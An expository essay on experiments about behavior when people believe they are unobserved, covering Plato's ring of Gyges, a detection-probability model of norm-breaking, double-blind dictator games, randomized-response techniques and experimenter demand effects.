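# Beliefs about detection and imagined audiences in studies of unobserved behavior

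## What good behavior without observers is supposed to show

In studies of unobserved behavior, people act while believing, or while researchers hope they believe, that nobody can learn what they individually did. Psychologists, economists and criminologists use these experiments and field observations to find out why people follow norms, the shared rules about such things as honesty and fairness. Someone who returns a lost wallet in front of a crowd may want the crowd's approval, but that motive seems to be absent when nobody could ever know. Researchers therefore infer that a person who returns the wallet unobserved has internalized the norm, meaning that they hold it as their own. People who test AI models reason similarly when they take a model's conduct in a test as a guide to its conduct in ordinary use.

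We can infer from unobserved good behavior that a person holds a norm only if the person believes that nobody is watching and is not acting for an imagined audience. Someone who doubts the promise of secrecy, or who pictures a parent's face while deciding, may behave well for reasons that have little to do with holding the norm.

### The ring of Gyges

The thought experiment behind these studies is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates maintains that justice is worth having both for its own sake and for its results. To get a proof, Glaucon makes the opposing case as strongly as he can, though he says he does not believe it. On that view, people would most like to do wrong without being punished and would least like to suffer wrong without redress. They settle for justice as a compromise because they lack the power to get away with more.

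Glaucon backs this up with a story about a shepherd in Lydia, whom tradition calls Gyges. The shepherd takes a gold ring from a corpse in a chasm and finds that turning its setting toward his palm makes him invisible. He arranges to be sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man, and predicts that both men would behave alike.

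Glaucon's condition concerns belief, since he argues that a man does wrong "when he supposes himself to have the power to do wrong". The shepherd has good grounds for his belief because, in Benjamin Jowett's translation of *The Republic*, he makes "several trials of the ring" and gets the same result each time before he acts on it. A participant in an experiment has only a stranger's assurance that no one is watching, and often a single chance to act on it.

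Glaucon predicts that anyone with a ring that made them invisible would steal, and he concludes that nobody is willingly just. Modern researchers reverse the argument, reasoning that if some people wearing the ring still don't steal, those people are willingly just. Both arguments assume that the ring removes every reason for good conduct that comes from other people and changes nothing else.

Glaucon also sees why good conduct in ordinary life cannot settle the matter. A man whom others think just will receive honors and gifts, so nobody can tell whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the rewards. Experimenters call this a confound, a factor other than the one under study that could produce the same result. To remove it, Glaucon goes further than the ring. He gives the perfectly just man a lifelong reputation for the worst injustice, with the punishments that follow, and gives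 the perfectly unjust man a spotless name, so that every outside incentive favors injustice. Experimenters must not harm their participants, so they have mostly used only the equivalent of the ring, which is to let people believe they are unobserved.

### Internalization and the rival account

Internalization means holding a norm as one's own, so that one follows it without expecting reward or punishment from others. Definitions in the research literature are similar. *How we learn social norms* (2023), a review, contrasts a person's own motive with "external surveillance or sanction", and *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* (2023) describes norms that have become goals in themselves and motivate people to act regardless of other payoffs. Researchers can't observe a motive directly, so they look for a sign of it, usually conduct that continues when enforcement stops. A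 Stanford University page describes internalization as what keeps valued behavior going "without constant monitoring or enforcement".

Good behavior without observers is weaker evidence of a person's own values than it looks. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, restated a theory of social influence he had worked out in the 1950s. It describes three processes, one more than the simple inference from behavior to values considers. People who comply go along with others to gain a reward or approval, and their conduct tends to appear only when those others can observe it. People who identify go along to keep up a relationship that helps define who they are. They need no observer, though the relationship has to be on their minds at the time. People who internalize go along because the conduct fits their values, and they tend to act accordingly whenever those values are relevant.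 If Kelman is right, good behavior in an empty room counts against compliance but does not rule out identification. A student who refrains from cheating because she is thinking of an old teacher may be identifying with the teacher.

The rival account holds that adults keep behaving decently because others keep watching, praising, blaming and shunning them, and that the decency would go if all this stopped for long enough. In *The Republic*, Glaucon's brother Adeimantus says that if parents and poets had praised justice for what it does in the soul, everyone would have been "his own watchman". Because they praised its rewards instead, he argues, people have to keep watch on one another. Control theory in criminology, associated with Travis Hirschi, is a related modern view. Grasmick and Bursik (1990), in *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, connect the theory with the fear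 of losing the respect of friends, family and employers.

Some people fit neither group. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory that people follow social norms to the extent that they believe others commonly do so. Someone who follows norms for this reason might behave well alone but stop after hearing that everyone else cheats.

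In most of daily life the two main accounts predict the same conduct, because people are seldom out of one another's reach for long. Their predictions differ where enforcement lapses, such as in a cash business that no auditor will visit, on a night shift without a supervisor, or in a city whose police have left after a flood. If adults have internalized the relevant norms, much of their good conduct should continue in these settings, and a society can leave a good deal unmonitored. If the enforcement account is right, conduct should worsen as people learn that nobody is checking, and the people who do the monitoring will need to be monitored too. Experiments without observers seem to test the two accounts directly, but good behavior in them is evidence for the enforcement account if participants behaved well because they suspected that someone was watching.

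### A model of the decision

An inequality helps to keep the possible motives apart. A person breaks a norm if

g > p × L + a + c

Here g is the gain from breaking the norm. The perceived detection probability, p, is the chance the person assigns to being found out, whatever the true chance, and L is the loss from being found out. The cost of an imagined audience's disapproval is a, and c is the cost in the person's own eyes, such as guilt or a lower opinion of oneself. Neither a nor c depends on detection. All terms except p are in dollars, with L, a and c each measured as the sum of money whose loss would feel equally bad.

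The part with g, p and L comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Grasmick and Bursik kept this calculation and added threats from conscience and from people whose opinion matters to the offender. They treat each threat as varying in certainty and severity. For legal penalties they multiply the two, so even a severe penalty does not deter someone who believes there is no chance of arrest.

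Their categories do not exactly match the letters above. The embarrassment they describe comes from people who might lose respect for the offender. Those people could hardly do so without learning of the act, so most of this embarrassment belongs in p × L. The term a covers people who will never learn of the act. A believer thinks an all-seeing god is a real observer, so the god's anger also belongs in p × L, with p at its maximum. Adeimantus considers the objection that the gods cannot be deceived, and replies that there may be no gods, which would make p zero, or that sacrifices may buy them off, which would make L zero.

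An experimenter who wants to measure internalization wants to know c, and sees only whether the person broke the norm. When the person did not, rearranging the inequality gives

c ≥ g − p × L − a

If p and a are both zero, good conduct shows that c is at least as large as the gain the person passed up. The experimenter can set the true probability of detection to zero, for instance by never collecting names, but cannot set p, which is the participant's own estimate of that probability.

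Suppose that a student can gain $10 by cheating, and that exposure would feel as bad as losing $150. The $150 stands for the humiliation of facing a professor who may later grade the student's work or write a reference. If the student puts the chance of exposure at 7%, the expected loss is 0.07 × 150, or $10.50, which is more than the $10 gain. The student would therefore stay honest even if the inner cost of cheating, c, were zero. The experimenter can conclude only that c is at least minus fifty cents.

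The break-even suspicion in this case is 10/150, a little under 7%. It falls to 4% if the student also imagines somebody's disapproval, with a at $4. A larger temptation makes the test more demanding. For $100, the student would need to put the chance of exposure at about 67% to be deterred if L stays at $150, though a larger theft may well bring a larger disgrace. The low figure in the original case is awkward because a student who thinks the assurance of secrecy is 93% likely to be good might sincerely tick a box saying "I believed it".

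Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, thought that p never reaches zero for anyone. Someone who secretly breaks the social compact cannot be confident of staying undiscovered, "even if he has already escaped ten thousand times", because the secret could come out any time before death. Epicurus also held that injustice is bad only because it brings fear of discovery. A consistent follower with a c of zero would therefore behave well when alone, even if promised anonymity.

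The model is crude. Grasmick and Bursik call expected utility "admittedly unrefined", and people may treat a 7% chance as zero or give it too much weight. The terms may also move together, since a person with a tender conscience could be quicker to imagine observers. Finally, c is finite. Grasmick and Bursik hold that people can violate a norm they have internalized, and they treat the prospect of guilt as one deterrent among others. Someone whose guilt would weigh as much as $8 has internalized the norm but will still break it for $10 if nothing else deters them. A single lapse therefore does not prove that the norm was never internalized.

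### The dictator game and errors in both directions

Much of the experimental work uses the dictator game. In the version that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) describe in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, one player decides how to divide £10 with another, who cannot refuse or retaliate. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, so any gift needs explaining. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, trace the dispute over why dictators give back to Glaucon and Socrates. Dictators may care about the recipient, or they may care about how others regard them. The game fits the inequality only loosely. If fairness requires an even split, g is the £5 that a selfish dictator withholds, but a dictator can also give a token £1, and it is unclear whether that follows the norm or breaks it.

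In a plain laboratory version, the experimenter can see who gave what, which is a confound of the kind Glaucon described. The economists Steven Levitt and John List, whose objections Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, include scrutiny by experimenters and doubtful anonymity among the reasons not to extend such results to life outside the laboratory. The standard remedy is double-blind payment, which keeps even the experimenter from linking a choice to a person. Koch and Normann used padded envelopes holding coins and metal discs of matching size and weight. They gave a couple of participants only discs, so an envelope returned without money didn't show that its holder had kept any. This addresses the actual probability of detection, but participants may still doubt that they are anonymous.

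Secrecy also doesn't hide what a study is about. Participants can still infer its topic, or what the experimenter expects of them, from features of the study called demand characteristics. Someone who receives ten coins and an envelope for sending some of them to a stranger can guess that the topic is generosity, and may give in order to be a good participant. Another person may treat the task as a puzzle about maximizing earnings and keep all ten coins.

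Participants' mistaken beliefs can also make internalization look stronger or weaker than it is. Someone with a c of zero may behave well because they think they are being watched, while someone with a strong conscience may behave badly because they think nobody is really affected. How much people disapprove of their own act depends on what they believe they are doing, and keeping £10 from a recipient who does not exist wrongs no one. Koch and Normann also took precautions against such beliefs. They posted the money to people picked at random from telephone directories, and they had participants draw lots in the open for the job of monitor so that nobody would suspect the experimenters of planting an accomplice.

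The two errors can cancel out in the total and still lead to wrong conclusions about individuals. Suppose that 40 of 100 participants have internalized the norm. If 20 of them decide that the recipient is invented and take the money, while 20 of the other 60 suspect a hidden record and behave well, the experimenter counts 40 well-behaved people. That total matches the number who have internalized the norm, but half of the people counted have not.

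## Whether participants believe a promise of anonymity

Until the early 1990s, economists called a bargaining experiment anonymous if the players did not know one another. The experimenter still knew who had chosen what, and the players knew that, so a dictator who cared about the experimenter's opinion saw detection as certain. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991; journal publication 1994) suggested that dictators might worry that the experimenter would leave greedy people out of later paid sessions, or might simply dislike looking greedy. To remove both motives, the four economists designed a procedure in which only the dictator could learn what the dictator gave.

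### Envelopes, blank slips and a paid monitor

The experimenters recruited 15 people to room A and 14 to room B, and paid each of them $5 for turning up. One person in room A became the monitor and earned another $10. The monitor called the other 14 to the back of the room one at a time and handed each an unmarked, opaque envelope. Twelve of the envelopes each held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The other two each held only 20 blank slips.

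Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, which hid the envelope's contents. Those with money pocketed ten items, in any mixture of bills and slips, and left ten in the envelope. Those with only slips did the same. Everyone then sealed the envelope, dropped it in a collection box and was free to leave. The monitor took the envelopes to room B, opened one for each person there, recorded the contents on a sheet without names, and gave that person the contents.

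Each step addresses a particular suspicion. The cardboard box is for participants who suspect a neighbor might peek. The slips make every sealed envelope equally thick, as the metal discs did in Koch and Normann's study. The monitor, a participant like the others, handles the envelopes in place of the staff and checks that the staff follow the printed instructions. The two envelopes without money give everyone an excuse for leaving no money. If eight of the twelve dictators with money keep it all, ten envelopes reach room B containing only paper, and a recipient who gets one of them knows there is a two-in-ten chance that it never held any money.

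Those two envelopes also help if everyone is selfish. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, part of an online handbook of experimental economics, points out that without them, experimenters who found only paper in every envelope would know what each person had done. With them, the experimenters would know a little less, though they could still infer a 12/14, or 86%, probability that any given person had kept $10.

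Participants still have to take some things on trust. A determined skeptic could suspect that the envelopes have invisible marks, that there is a camera in the box, that the monitor works for the experimenters, or that no one is sitting in room B.

Across three sessions, 36 dictators had money to divide. About two-thirds gave nothing, and 84% gave either nothing or $1. The average gift was $0.92, or 9.2% of the money. Two dictators gave $5 and one gave $9, which together made up $19 of the roughly $33 given by all 36. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that in an ordinary $10 game run by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, 79% of dictators gave something and the average gift was $2.33.

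Hoffman and colleagues concluded that generosity in these games depends overwhelmingly on what others will know. They thought the share of dictators who gave $3 or more, 11%, was close to the true measure of fairness as a private preference. Even a $1 gift under secrecy is weak evidence of such a preference. A dictator might see a one-in-ten chance of exposure, be willing to pay $10 to avoid looking stingy, and think a $1 gift is enough to avoid it. The expected loss from giving nothing is then $1, the same as the cost of the gift, so the dictator could give $1 without any private preference for fairness.

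### Wording as a rival explanation

The gap between $2.33 and $0.92 is large, but the two games differed in their instructions as well as in anonymity. Bolton and colleagues compared the versions side by side, and the table gives their figures for games over $10.

| Version | How the instructions described the task | Could the experimenter link choices to people? | Dictators | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
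| Forsythe and colleagues | Dividing a sum "provisionally allocated" to the pair | Yes | 24 | $2.33 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, exchange | A seller naming a price that the buyer must pay | Yes | 24 | $2.67 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, contest | The same sale, with sellers who earned the role in a quiz | Yes | 24 | $1.25 |
| Hoffman and colleagues, double-blind | Leaving bills and slips in an envelope | No | 36 | $0.92 |
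| Hoffman and colleagues, second double-blind version | The same, without the monitor or the moneyless envelopes | Only if everyone gave nothing | 41 | $1.05 |

Anonymity does not easily explain the results of the contest version. Its dictators had won their position in a current-events quiz, and the experimenter could see what they gave. They still gave only $1.25 on average, and in the original analysis their gifts did not differ significantly from those in the double-blind version (p = 0.09). Feeling that one has earned the money apparently lowers giving nearly as much as secrecy does. The two can also work together. Buchanan (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, describes an experiment by Cherry and colleagues in which anonymous dictators with earned money and high stakes kept everything 97% of the time.

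Bolton and colleagues argued that wording could explain some or all of the apparent effect of anonymity. Being told that a sum belongs provisionally to both players may create a sense of obligation that an envelope of bills does not. On this account, the double-blind dictators had less of a norm to follow, so their low gifts are little evidence of how much an observer matters.

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith partly addressed this problem in 1996 by running four versions of the experiment that removed the protections step by step. According to EconPort's summary, the first used the original procedure, and the second dropped the monitor and the two envelopes without money. In the third, the experimenters opened each envelope at their own desk, out of the other participants' sight, and so learned who had given what. In the fourth, dictators filled in a form instead of handling cash, and the experimenter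 read it and paid them in person.

The comparison between the second and third versions is the most informative because only the experimenter's knowledge changes. Gifts rose across the four versions in the order the economists had predicted, but most differences between pairs of versions were not statistically significant. The trend is some evidence that anonymity affects giving, but it doesn't show whether any single protection made a difference.

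### Experiments that changed only anonymity

Bolton and colleagues ran their own test at Penn State University in 1993, with a $10 game and nearly the same instructions in both conditions. In the comparison group, 27 dictators sat in cubicles and each chose one of six cards, with options ranging from keeping everything to splitting the money evenly. The monitor then paid them and so learned what each had chosen. In the anonymous group, dictators found $10 in bills and a small unmarked box on a tray. They put the recipient's share in the box, dropped it into a bin by the door, picked up an envelope with their $5 attendance fee, and left without reporting to anyone.

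The anonymous group gave slightly more than the comparison group, and a one-sided test for lower giving returned a p-value of 0.77. However, 56% of the comparison group gave nothing, which left little room for anonymity to reduce giving. The conditions also differed in how people gave, since one group handled cash and the other chose cards.

Bolton and colleagues pooled four conditions with 110 dictators in total, and the numbers they give for the other conditions suggest that the anonymous group had about 30. The average gift in the pooled data was $1.35, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely gifts scatter around their average) of $1.61. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a little over $1. If anonymity had cut giving in half, the test would have had about a 50% chance of missing it.

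In *Big Experimenter Is Watching You! Anonymity and Prosocial Behavior in the Laboratory*, Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011) responded to the complaint that earlier comparisons had changed other things along with anonymity. Their procedure made the same change in anonymity, and no other change, in three of the games that economists use most to study concern for others. They found no significant effect in any of the games. These three null results are harder to attribute to an accident of wording than the single one at Penn State, but they do not show that the effect is zero.

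Villagers who meet a visiting research team face to face may find it harder than university students to forget the experimenter. Vorlaufer (2018), in *Three Essays on Environment and Development*, notes that experimenters in the field often help people who cannot read well, and so see or record their decisions. Two earlier field comparisons were small. Cardenas, in Colombia, had 15 observations in the strictly anonymous condition. They came from sessions held in the same villages after the ordinary ones, so people may have talked about the experiment in between. Lesorogol and Ensminger found an effect of anonymity in a community in the United States but none in Kenya, where their anonymous groups had 16 and 23 people.

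Vorlaufer recruited 480 people in rural Namibia for a dictator game and a "joy-of-destruction" game, in which players can act out of spite. One condition was strictly anonymous. Another followed the same steps, except that each participant had an identification number that let the researchers trace the decision afterward. In a third, participants told the experimenter their decision privately, face to face.

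The traceable number made no significant difference in either game. The effect of telling the experimenter in person is less certain. The thesis reports kinder behavior under face-to-face disclosure in both games, but the journal article, *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior* (Vorlaufer, 2019), reports a significant change in only one of two comparisons and describes the evidence as inconsistent. The sample was large for this literature. If all 480 people had made decisions in both games, with 160 in each condition, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. If gifts varied as much as those at Penn State, that is about $0.50 out of $10. But recipients in a dictator game make no decision, so the real groups were probably smaller and the detectable difference larger.

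### Hiding a choice behind chance

In *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, Franzen and Pointner (2012) suspected that dictators give to look fair to the recipient and the experimenter, and that the standard double-blind procedure does not fully remove this motive. In two experiments with 290 participants, they used the randomized-response technique, which mixes chance into each answer so that nobody can read a person's choice from it. Giving fell to negligible amounts compared with the standard double-blind condition. They concluded that people follow their own interest closely once anonymity is convincing.

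The technique dates from the 1960s, when survey researchers wanted honest answers to embarrassing questions. *Anonymity and incentives* (Thielmann, Heck and Hilbig, 2016) used one of the simplest versions in a game other than the dictator game. In a dictator game, this version would show each participant two statements, such as "I kept all the money" and "I was born in April or May." The participant would report only whether exactly one statement is true, with "both" and "neither" counted as the same answer. An experimenter who does not know the participant's birthday cannot tell from this answer whether the participant kept all the money.

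The experimenter can work out the group's rate because the share of people born in those two months is known, at about 2/12. Suppose 600 people take part and 420 of them, or 70%, kept everything. About 70 of the 420 were born in April or May, so both statements are true for them, and exactly one is true for the other 350. Of the 180 who gave something, about 30 were born in those months, so exactly one statement is true for them, and neither is true for the remaining 150. The experimenter sees only that 70 + 150 = 220 people answer "both or neither" and 350 + 30 = 380 answer "exactly one."

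Let k be the unknown share who kept everything, and let s be the share who answer "both or neither." Then

s = k × 1/6 + (1 − k) × 5/6

and solving for k gives

k = (5/6 − s) ÷ (2/3)

With s at 220/600, or 0.367, k is 0.70, which is the true rate. In this example, the noise makes the estimate's standard error about 1.6 times as large as it would be with direct questions, so the experimenter needs about two and a half times as many people for the same precision. Thielmann and colleagues assigned 626 participants to the randomized version and a little over 300 to each of two direct versions.

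An answer under this system is ambiguous but still informative. Of the 380 people who answer "exactly one," 350 kept everything, so an experimenter who guessed that any one of them had been selfish would be right 92% of the time. If everyone keeps their word, the envelopes conceal more than the birthday question does, because they leave the experimenter with no individual answers. But the birthday question requires less trust, since a participant whose birthday the experimenter does not know has deniability even if the experimenter dishonestly records every answer beside a name.

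In the birthday version of Franzen and Pointner's experiment, at least, confusion about the instructions could not by itself have made giving nearly disappear. People who answer at random split evenly, and putting 0.5 into the formula gives an estimate of 50% selfish, so confusion pulls the result toward 50%. Franzen and Pointner also checked whether the technique suited the task.

Thielmann and colleagues found a similar fall in the trust game. In this game, one player may hand over €3, which the experimenter triples, and the other player decides how much to return. Fewer people said they would hand over the money when the technique protected their answers. The choices in that version were hypothetical, so the fall shows that people describe themselves as more trusting when their answers can be read, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do with real money.

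### Two readings of a null result

Introducing strict anonymity might leave behavior unchanged because participants never cared about the experimenter's opinion, in which case L, the loss from exposure, was already close to zero. It might also leave behavior unchanged because participants cared but did not believe the promise, so p, the probability they assigned to exposure, did not change. Ordinary experiments already measure private motives well only if the first explanation is correct.

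A real effect can be hidden if only some participants believe the promise of anonymity. If believers give $1 less, but only half of the anonymous group believes the promise, the group's average falls by $0.50. Under those conditions, the Penn State test would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if each believer had cut their gift by more than $2, which is more than the average dictator gave in the first place.

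The obvious way to find out whether participants believed a promise of anonymity is to ask them. In the full procedures printed by Hoffman and colleagues and by Bolton and colleagues, the dictators leave once they have handed in the money. An exit interview would have seemed inconsistent with the promise that nobody would ask about their decision. Kogler, Olsen and Bogaers (2020) did ask participants what they believed in *Enhanced anonymity in tax experiments does not affect compliance*, a study of 131 psychology students in the Netherlands. The students earned income in each of 12 rounds, chose how much tax to pay on it, and risked an audit and a fine.

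One group of students had the usual arrangements, signing up with a student number, meeting the experimenter, and working in cubicles with the doors open. The other group had stronger anonymity protection at sign-up, during the task, and at payment. Afterward, the students rated how anonymous they had felt at each stage on a five-point scale. Those with stronger protection reported feeling more anonymous but did not pay less tax.

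This result is direct evidence against the disbelief reading, because participants' belief in their anonymity rose but their behavior did not change. However, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller effect. A higher belief rating also does not show that suspicion fell below the break-even point, which may be only a few percent for a small temptation. Finally, a tax game with announced audits may make people think about the auditor rather than the experimenter, so the result may not apply to gifts.

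In the Namibian data, participants with a traceable number behaved like those whom nobody could trace. Vorlaufer suggests in the thesis that deciding in private made people feel anonymous, even though the researchers could look up their answers later. Participants may have cared about being seen but felt unseen in both conditions. A null result would then mean that further secrecy changed nothing because the ordinary procedure had already reassured people.

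Franzen and Pointner's finding is the best evidence that some participants doubt a promise of anonymity. If the standard double-blind procedure had already convinced everyone, a stronger disguise should not have reduced giving further. But mixing answers with chance can also make people feel less responsible for the outcome, which would lower c, the damage to the person's self-image, without changing p. We can't tell from the drop in giving which term changed.

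### Whether secrecy invites selfishness

The low-giving results may also understate how many people have a strong private norm. Someone given an unmarked envelope and a cardboard box to open it in may conclude that the experimenters expect people to take the money. The two envelopes without money could add to this impression, because everyone then knows that some recipients will get nothing whatever the dictators do. If secrecy makes keeping everything look acceptable, people who hold such a norm may set it aside.

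The first experiment in Krysowski and Tremewan's *Why Does Anonymity Make Us Misbehave* (2020) had 162 participants. Dictators divided €10, knowing that the recipient would either see their photograph and first name or learn only the amount. Dictators gave less when the recipient could not identify them.

To measure the norm itself, a second experiment had 147 other people read the dictators' instructions and rate how socially appropriate each of the 11 possible divisions was. Participants earned €10 if their rating of a randomly chosen division matched the most common rating in their session, which gave them a reason to report the shared standard instead of a personal opinion. They did not judge selfish divisions more acceptable under anonymity, and women judged them less acceptable. Krysowski and Tremewan then estimated how much money dictators would give up to follow the norm, and found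 that this amount dropped sharply under anonymity. They concluded that the anonymous dictators knew they were breaking a norm and cared less about it.

However, their anonymity was from the recipient and involved no special boxes or envelopes, so it does not settle whether participants would read something into a more theatrical procedure. They also describe an experiment by Schram and Charness that points the other way. Small groups advised dictators on what they ought to do, and the advice was less selfish when the dictator's choice would become public. This suggests that what people think a dictator ought to do can depend on who will see the choice. Sometimes the audience may even favor selfishness. Dufwenberg and Muren found that first-year economics students gave more when paid in private than in front of several hundred classmates, and a referee suggested that an aspiring economist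 might benefit from looking selfish to that crowd.

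## Suspicion of experimenters and guesses about a study's purpose

Double-blind payment hides who did what, but the experimenter still learns what the group did. A participant who wants the study to succeed, or wants it to make students look decent, can act on that wish anonymously. A more convincing promise of secrecy doesn't remove this influence, because it comes from what participants think the study is for.

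### Participants who want the study to work

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that people in an experiment try to work out its true purpose and then respond in a way that supports the hypothesis they think the researcher holds. He used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that help them guess, including campus rumors, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, almost anyone who takes the same test twice, with a treatment in between, can see that the researcher expects a change.

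Orne, who studied hypnosis, wanted a task so pointless that people who were not hypnotized would refuse it. The experimenter gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They carried on for several hours and, when asked about the task, tended to call it an endurance test or something similar. Removing a one-way screen from the room made little difference, so they were probably not working just because someone might be behind it. Each group had only three or four people, and Orne called the work highly informal.

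A more formal experiment showed that cues alone can produce results. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group had a red panic button, as in sensory deprivation experiments, though nothing deprived them of sensation. The other group had no button and believed they were there only for comparison. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and a combined test of all the measures gave a p-value of 0.001.

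Orne thought that students share the researcher's faith in science and want to be useful to it. After an experiment, they often ask whether they have ruined it. Orne suspected that cues about a study's purpose influence students most when they convey it "effectively but not obviously". Because students also want to be honest, those who become fully aware of what the researcher wants may act against it to avoid misleading science.

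In a study of unobserved behavior, participants who want to help the researchers could behave well or badly, depending on what they think the study is for. They will be honest if they think the researchers hope to find honesty, but may take money dishonestly if they think the researchers want to show how temptation works.

### Three suspicions with different effects

A participant who is promised secrecy may still suspect that someone is watching, that the study is a test of morals, or that the other person does not exist. These doubts affect different terms in the earlier inequality, in which a person breaks a norm if the gain exceeds p × L + a + c.

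People who suspect they are secretly being watched perceive a higher probability of detection, p, and behave better. A researcher who assumes that p is zero attributes the improvement to conscience and so overestimates internalization.

Someone who suspects that a study is testing their morals may be quite sure that nobody can trace their choice. They may still imagine the researchers' disapproval, which adds to *a*, or feel that the choice will reveal what sort of person they are, which adds to *c*. Both usually encourage good conduct, so internalization again looks stronger. The increase in *c* comes from the person's own conscience, but their conscience might influence them less on an ordinary day. The bias reverses if the participant decides that the researchers expect people to misbehave, and misbehaves to oblige them.

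Doubting that the other person exists lowers c, because taking the money then seems to harm no one. People behave worse as a result, which makes internalization look weaker than it is. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore (2001) raised this problem with double-blind designs in *Some doubts about measuring self-interest using dictator experiments* and tested it with traditional and modified dictator games. They argued that the secrecy may lead dictators to doubt that they have a real partner or to wonder what will happen to any money they leave, and that dictators may also see the exercise as a game. If so, these experiments systematically overstate self-interest.

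Suppose a dictator would feel $8 worth of guilt about withholding $5 from a real person, and none if the recipient were invented. If the dictator believes there is a probability q that the recipient is invented, the expected guilt is (1 − q) × $8. In an ordinary game, q might be 10%, and the experimenter's opinion might matter as much as $2. The dictator then weighs $7.20 + $2 = $9.20 against a gain of $5, and shares the money. Secrecy alone would remove the $2, and the remaining $7.20 would still outweigh the gain. But if the boxes and envelopes also raise q to 40%, the expected guilt falls to $4.80 and the dictator keeps the money. The researcher sees that giving stopped when nobody was watching and wrongly concludes that the dictator had shared only because of the observer.

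How much a doubt matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Zizzo (2013), in *Claims and confounds in economic experiments*, points out that a confound is a problem when it pushes behavior in the direction of the claim. If it pushes the other way and the evidence still supports the claim, the evidence is more striking. Doubt about the recipient therefore weakens Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that few dictators care about fairness in private, but it makes the gifts of those who gave anyway better evidence of a private norm. Suspicion of secret watching strengthens Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion and makes the gifts weaker evidence of a private norm.

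### What dictators infer from their options

Participants can guess a study's purpose from the choices it offers. In a standard dictator game, the options range from giving nothing to giving a lot. A dictator who gives nothing is choosing the most selfish option just after an authority figure handed over the money and asked about sharing it.

*On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) changed the dictators' options but kept the rest of the game the same. Students at the University of Maryland each received $5, and the dictators received another $5 that they could share. In a second condition, dictators could also take up to $1 from the other player, and in a third, up to $5. In a fourth, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

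| Condition | Dictator's options | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer to the other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Take $1 | Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Take $5 | Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Take $5, earned money | Give or take up to $5 | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

The share of dictators who gave fell by half when they also had the option to take $1. If dictators give because they care how much the other person ends up with, that option should matter only to people who want to take the dollar. Someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing has no obvious reason to stop giving. The size of the fall is uncertain because the standard game had only 24 dictators, and a 95% interval runs from about 13 to 59 percentage points. List notes that Bardsley had found a similar pattern in 2005.

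List suggests that dictators use the available options to work out which norm applies. When taking is possible, giving nothing no longer looks greedy, so people feel free to do it. But dictators may want to avoid looking like the greediest person either to the experimenter or to themselves, and List's design can't separate these motives. The second motive would belong in c.

When the money was earned, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. This restraint is a better sign of a norm than a gift in the standard game, because the dictators could take as much as they could give and passed up as much as $5. However, List based the instructions on Forsythe and colleagues' ordinary game, in which the experimenter could link choices to people, so the restraint is not evidence of how people behave when unobserved.

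Zizzo describes a more direct sign that some people give because they think they are supposed to. Zizzo and Fleming had people play a dictator game and another game in which they could destroy another player's money. Those who gave more tended to destroy more, as one would expect if they were doing what each game seemed to call for. If they had given out of concern for others, they should have destroyed less. Giving also correlated with scores on a questionnaire about sensitivity to social pressure.

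### Telling participants what the researchers hope for

Researchers can't remove every cue, so de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately added some in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. They told one group that the researchers hoped for or expected a higher choice, and another group that they hoped for or expected a lower one. If these open statements change people's choices at least as much as the hidden cues in the ordinary instructions do, then the average choice people would make with no cues lies between the averages of the two groups.

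In the weak version, participants read only that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to choose more, or less, than they normally would. Across 11 tasks, the gap between the two groups averaged about 0.13 standard deviations. In the strong version, participants read that they would be doing the researchers a favor by choosing more or less than usual, and the gap averaged about 0.6 standard deviations. If gifts in a $10 dictator game had a standard deviation of $1.61, as they did at Penn State, these gaps would be about $0.21 and $0.97. Most findings about giving would hold up despite a gap of $0.21. The larger gap exceeds the average gift of $0.92 in the original double-blind experiment, but few experimenters ask for a favor so openly.

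Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use the strong wording to reverse a finding. They took pairs of decisions that normally differ in a known direction, and compared the choices of people asked to go lower on the normally higher decision with the choices of people asked to go higher on the other. In one task, participants stated how much they would pay for a 10% chance of winning $10, which is worth $1 on average. People normally offer more than $1, and those asked to go low still offered about $1.74.

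The 236 undergraduates in the laboratory sample hardly responded to the requests, and none of the expected results disappeared. In two online samples, the requests did not reverse an expected difference either, but they did create a false one in a task that normally shows none. This matters for research on anonymity, which often reports no effect, because in a large enough sample even a small response to demand can look like an effect of secrecy.

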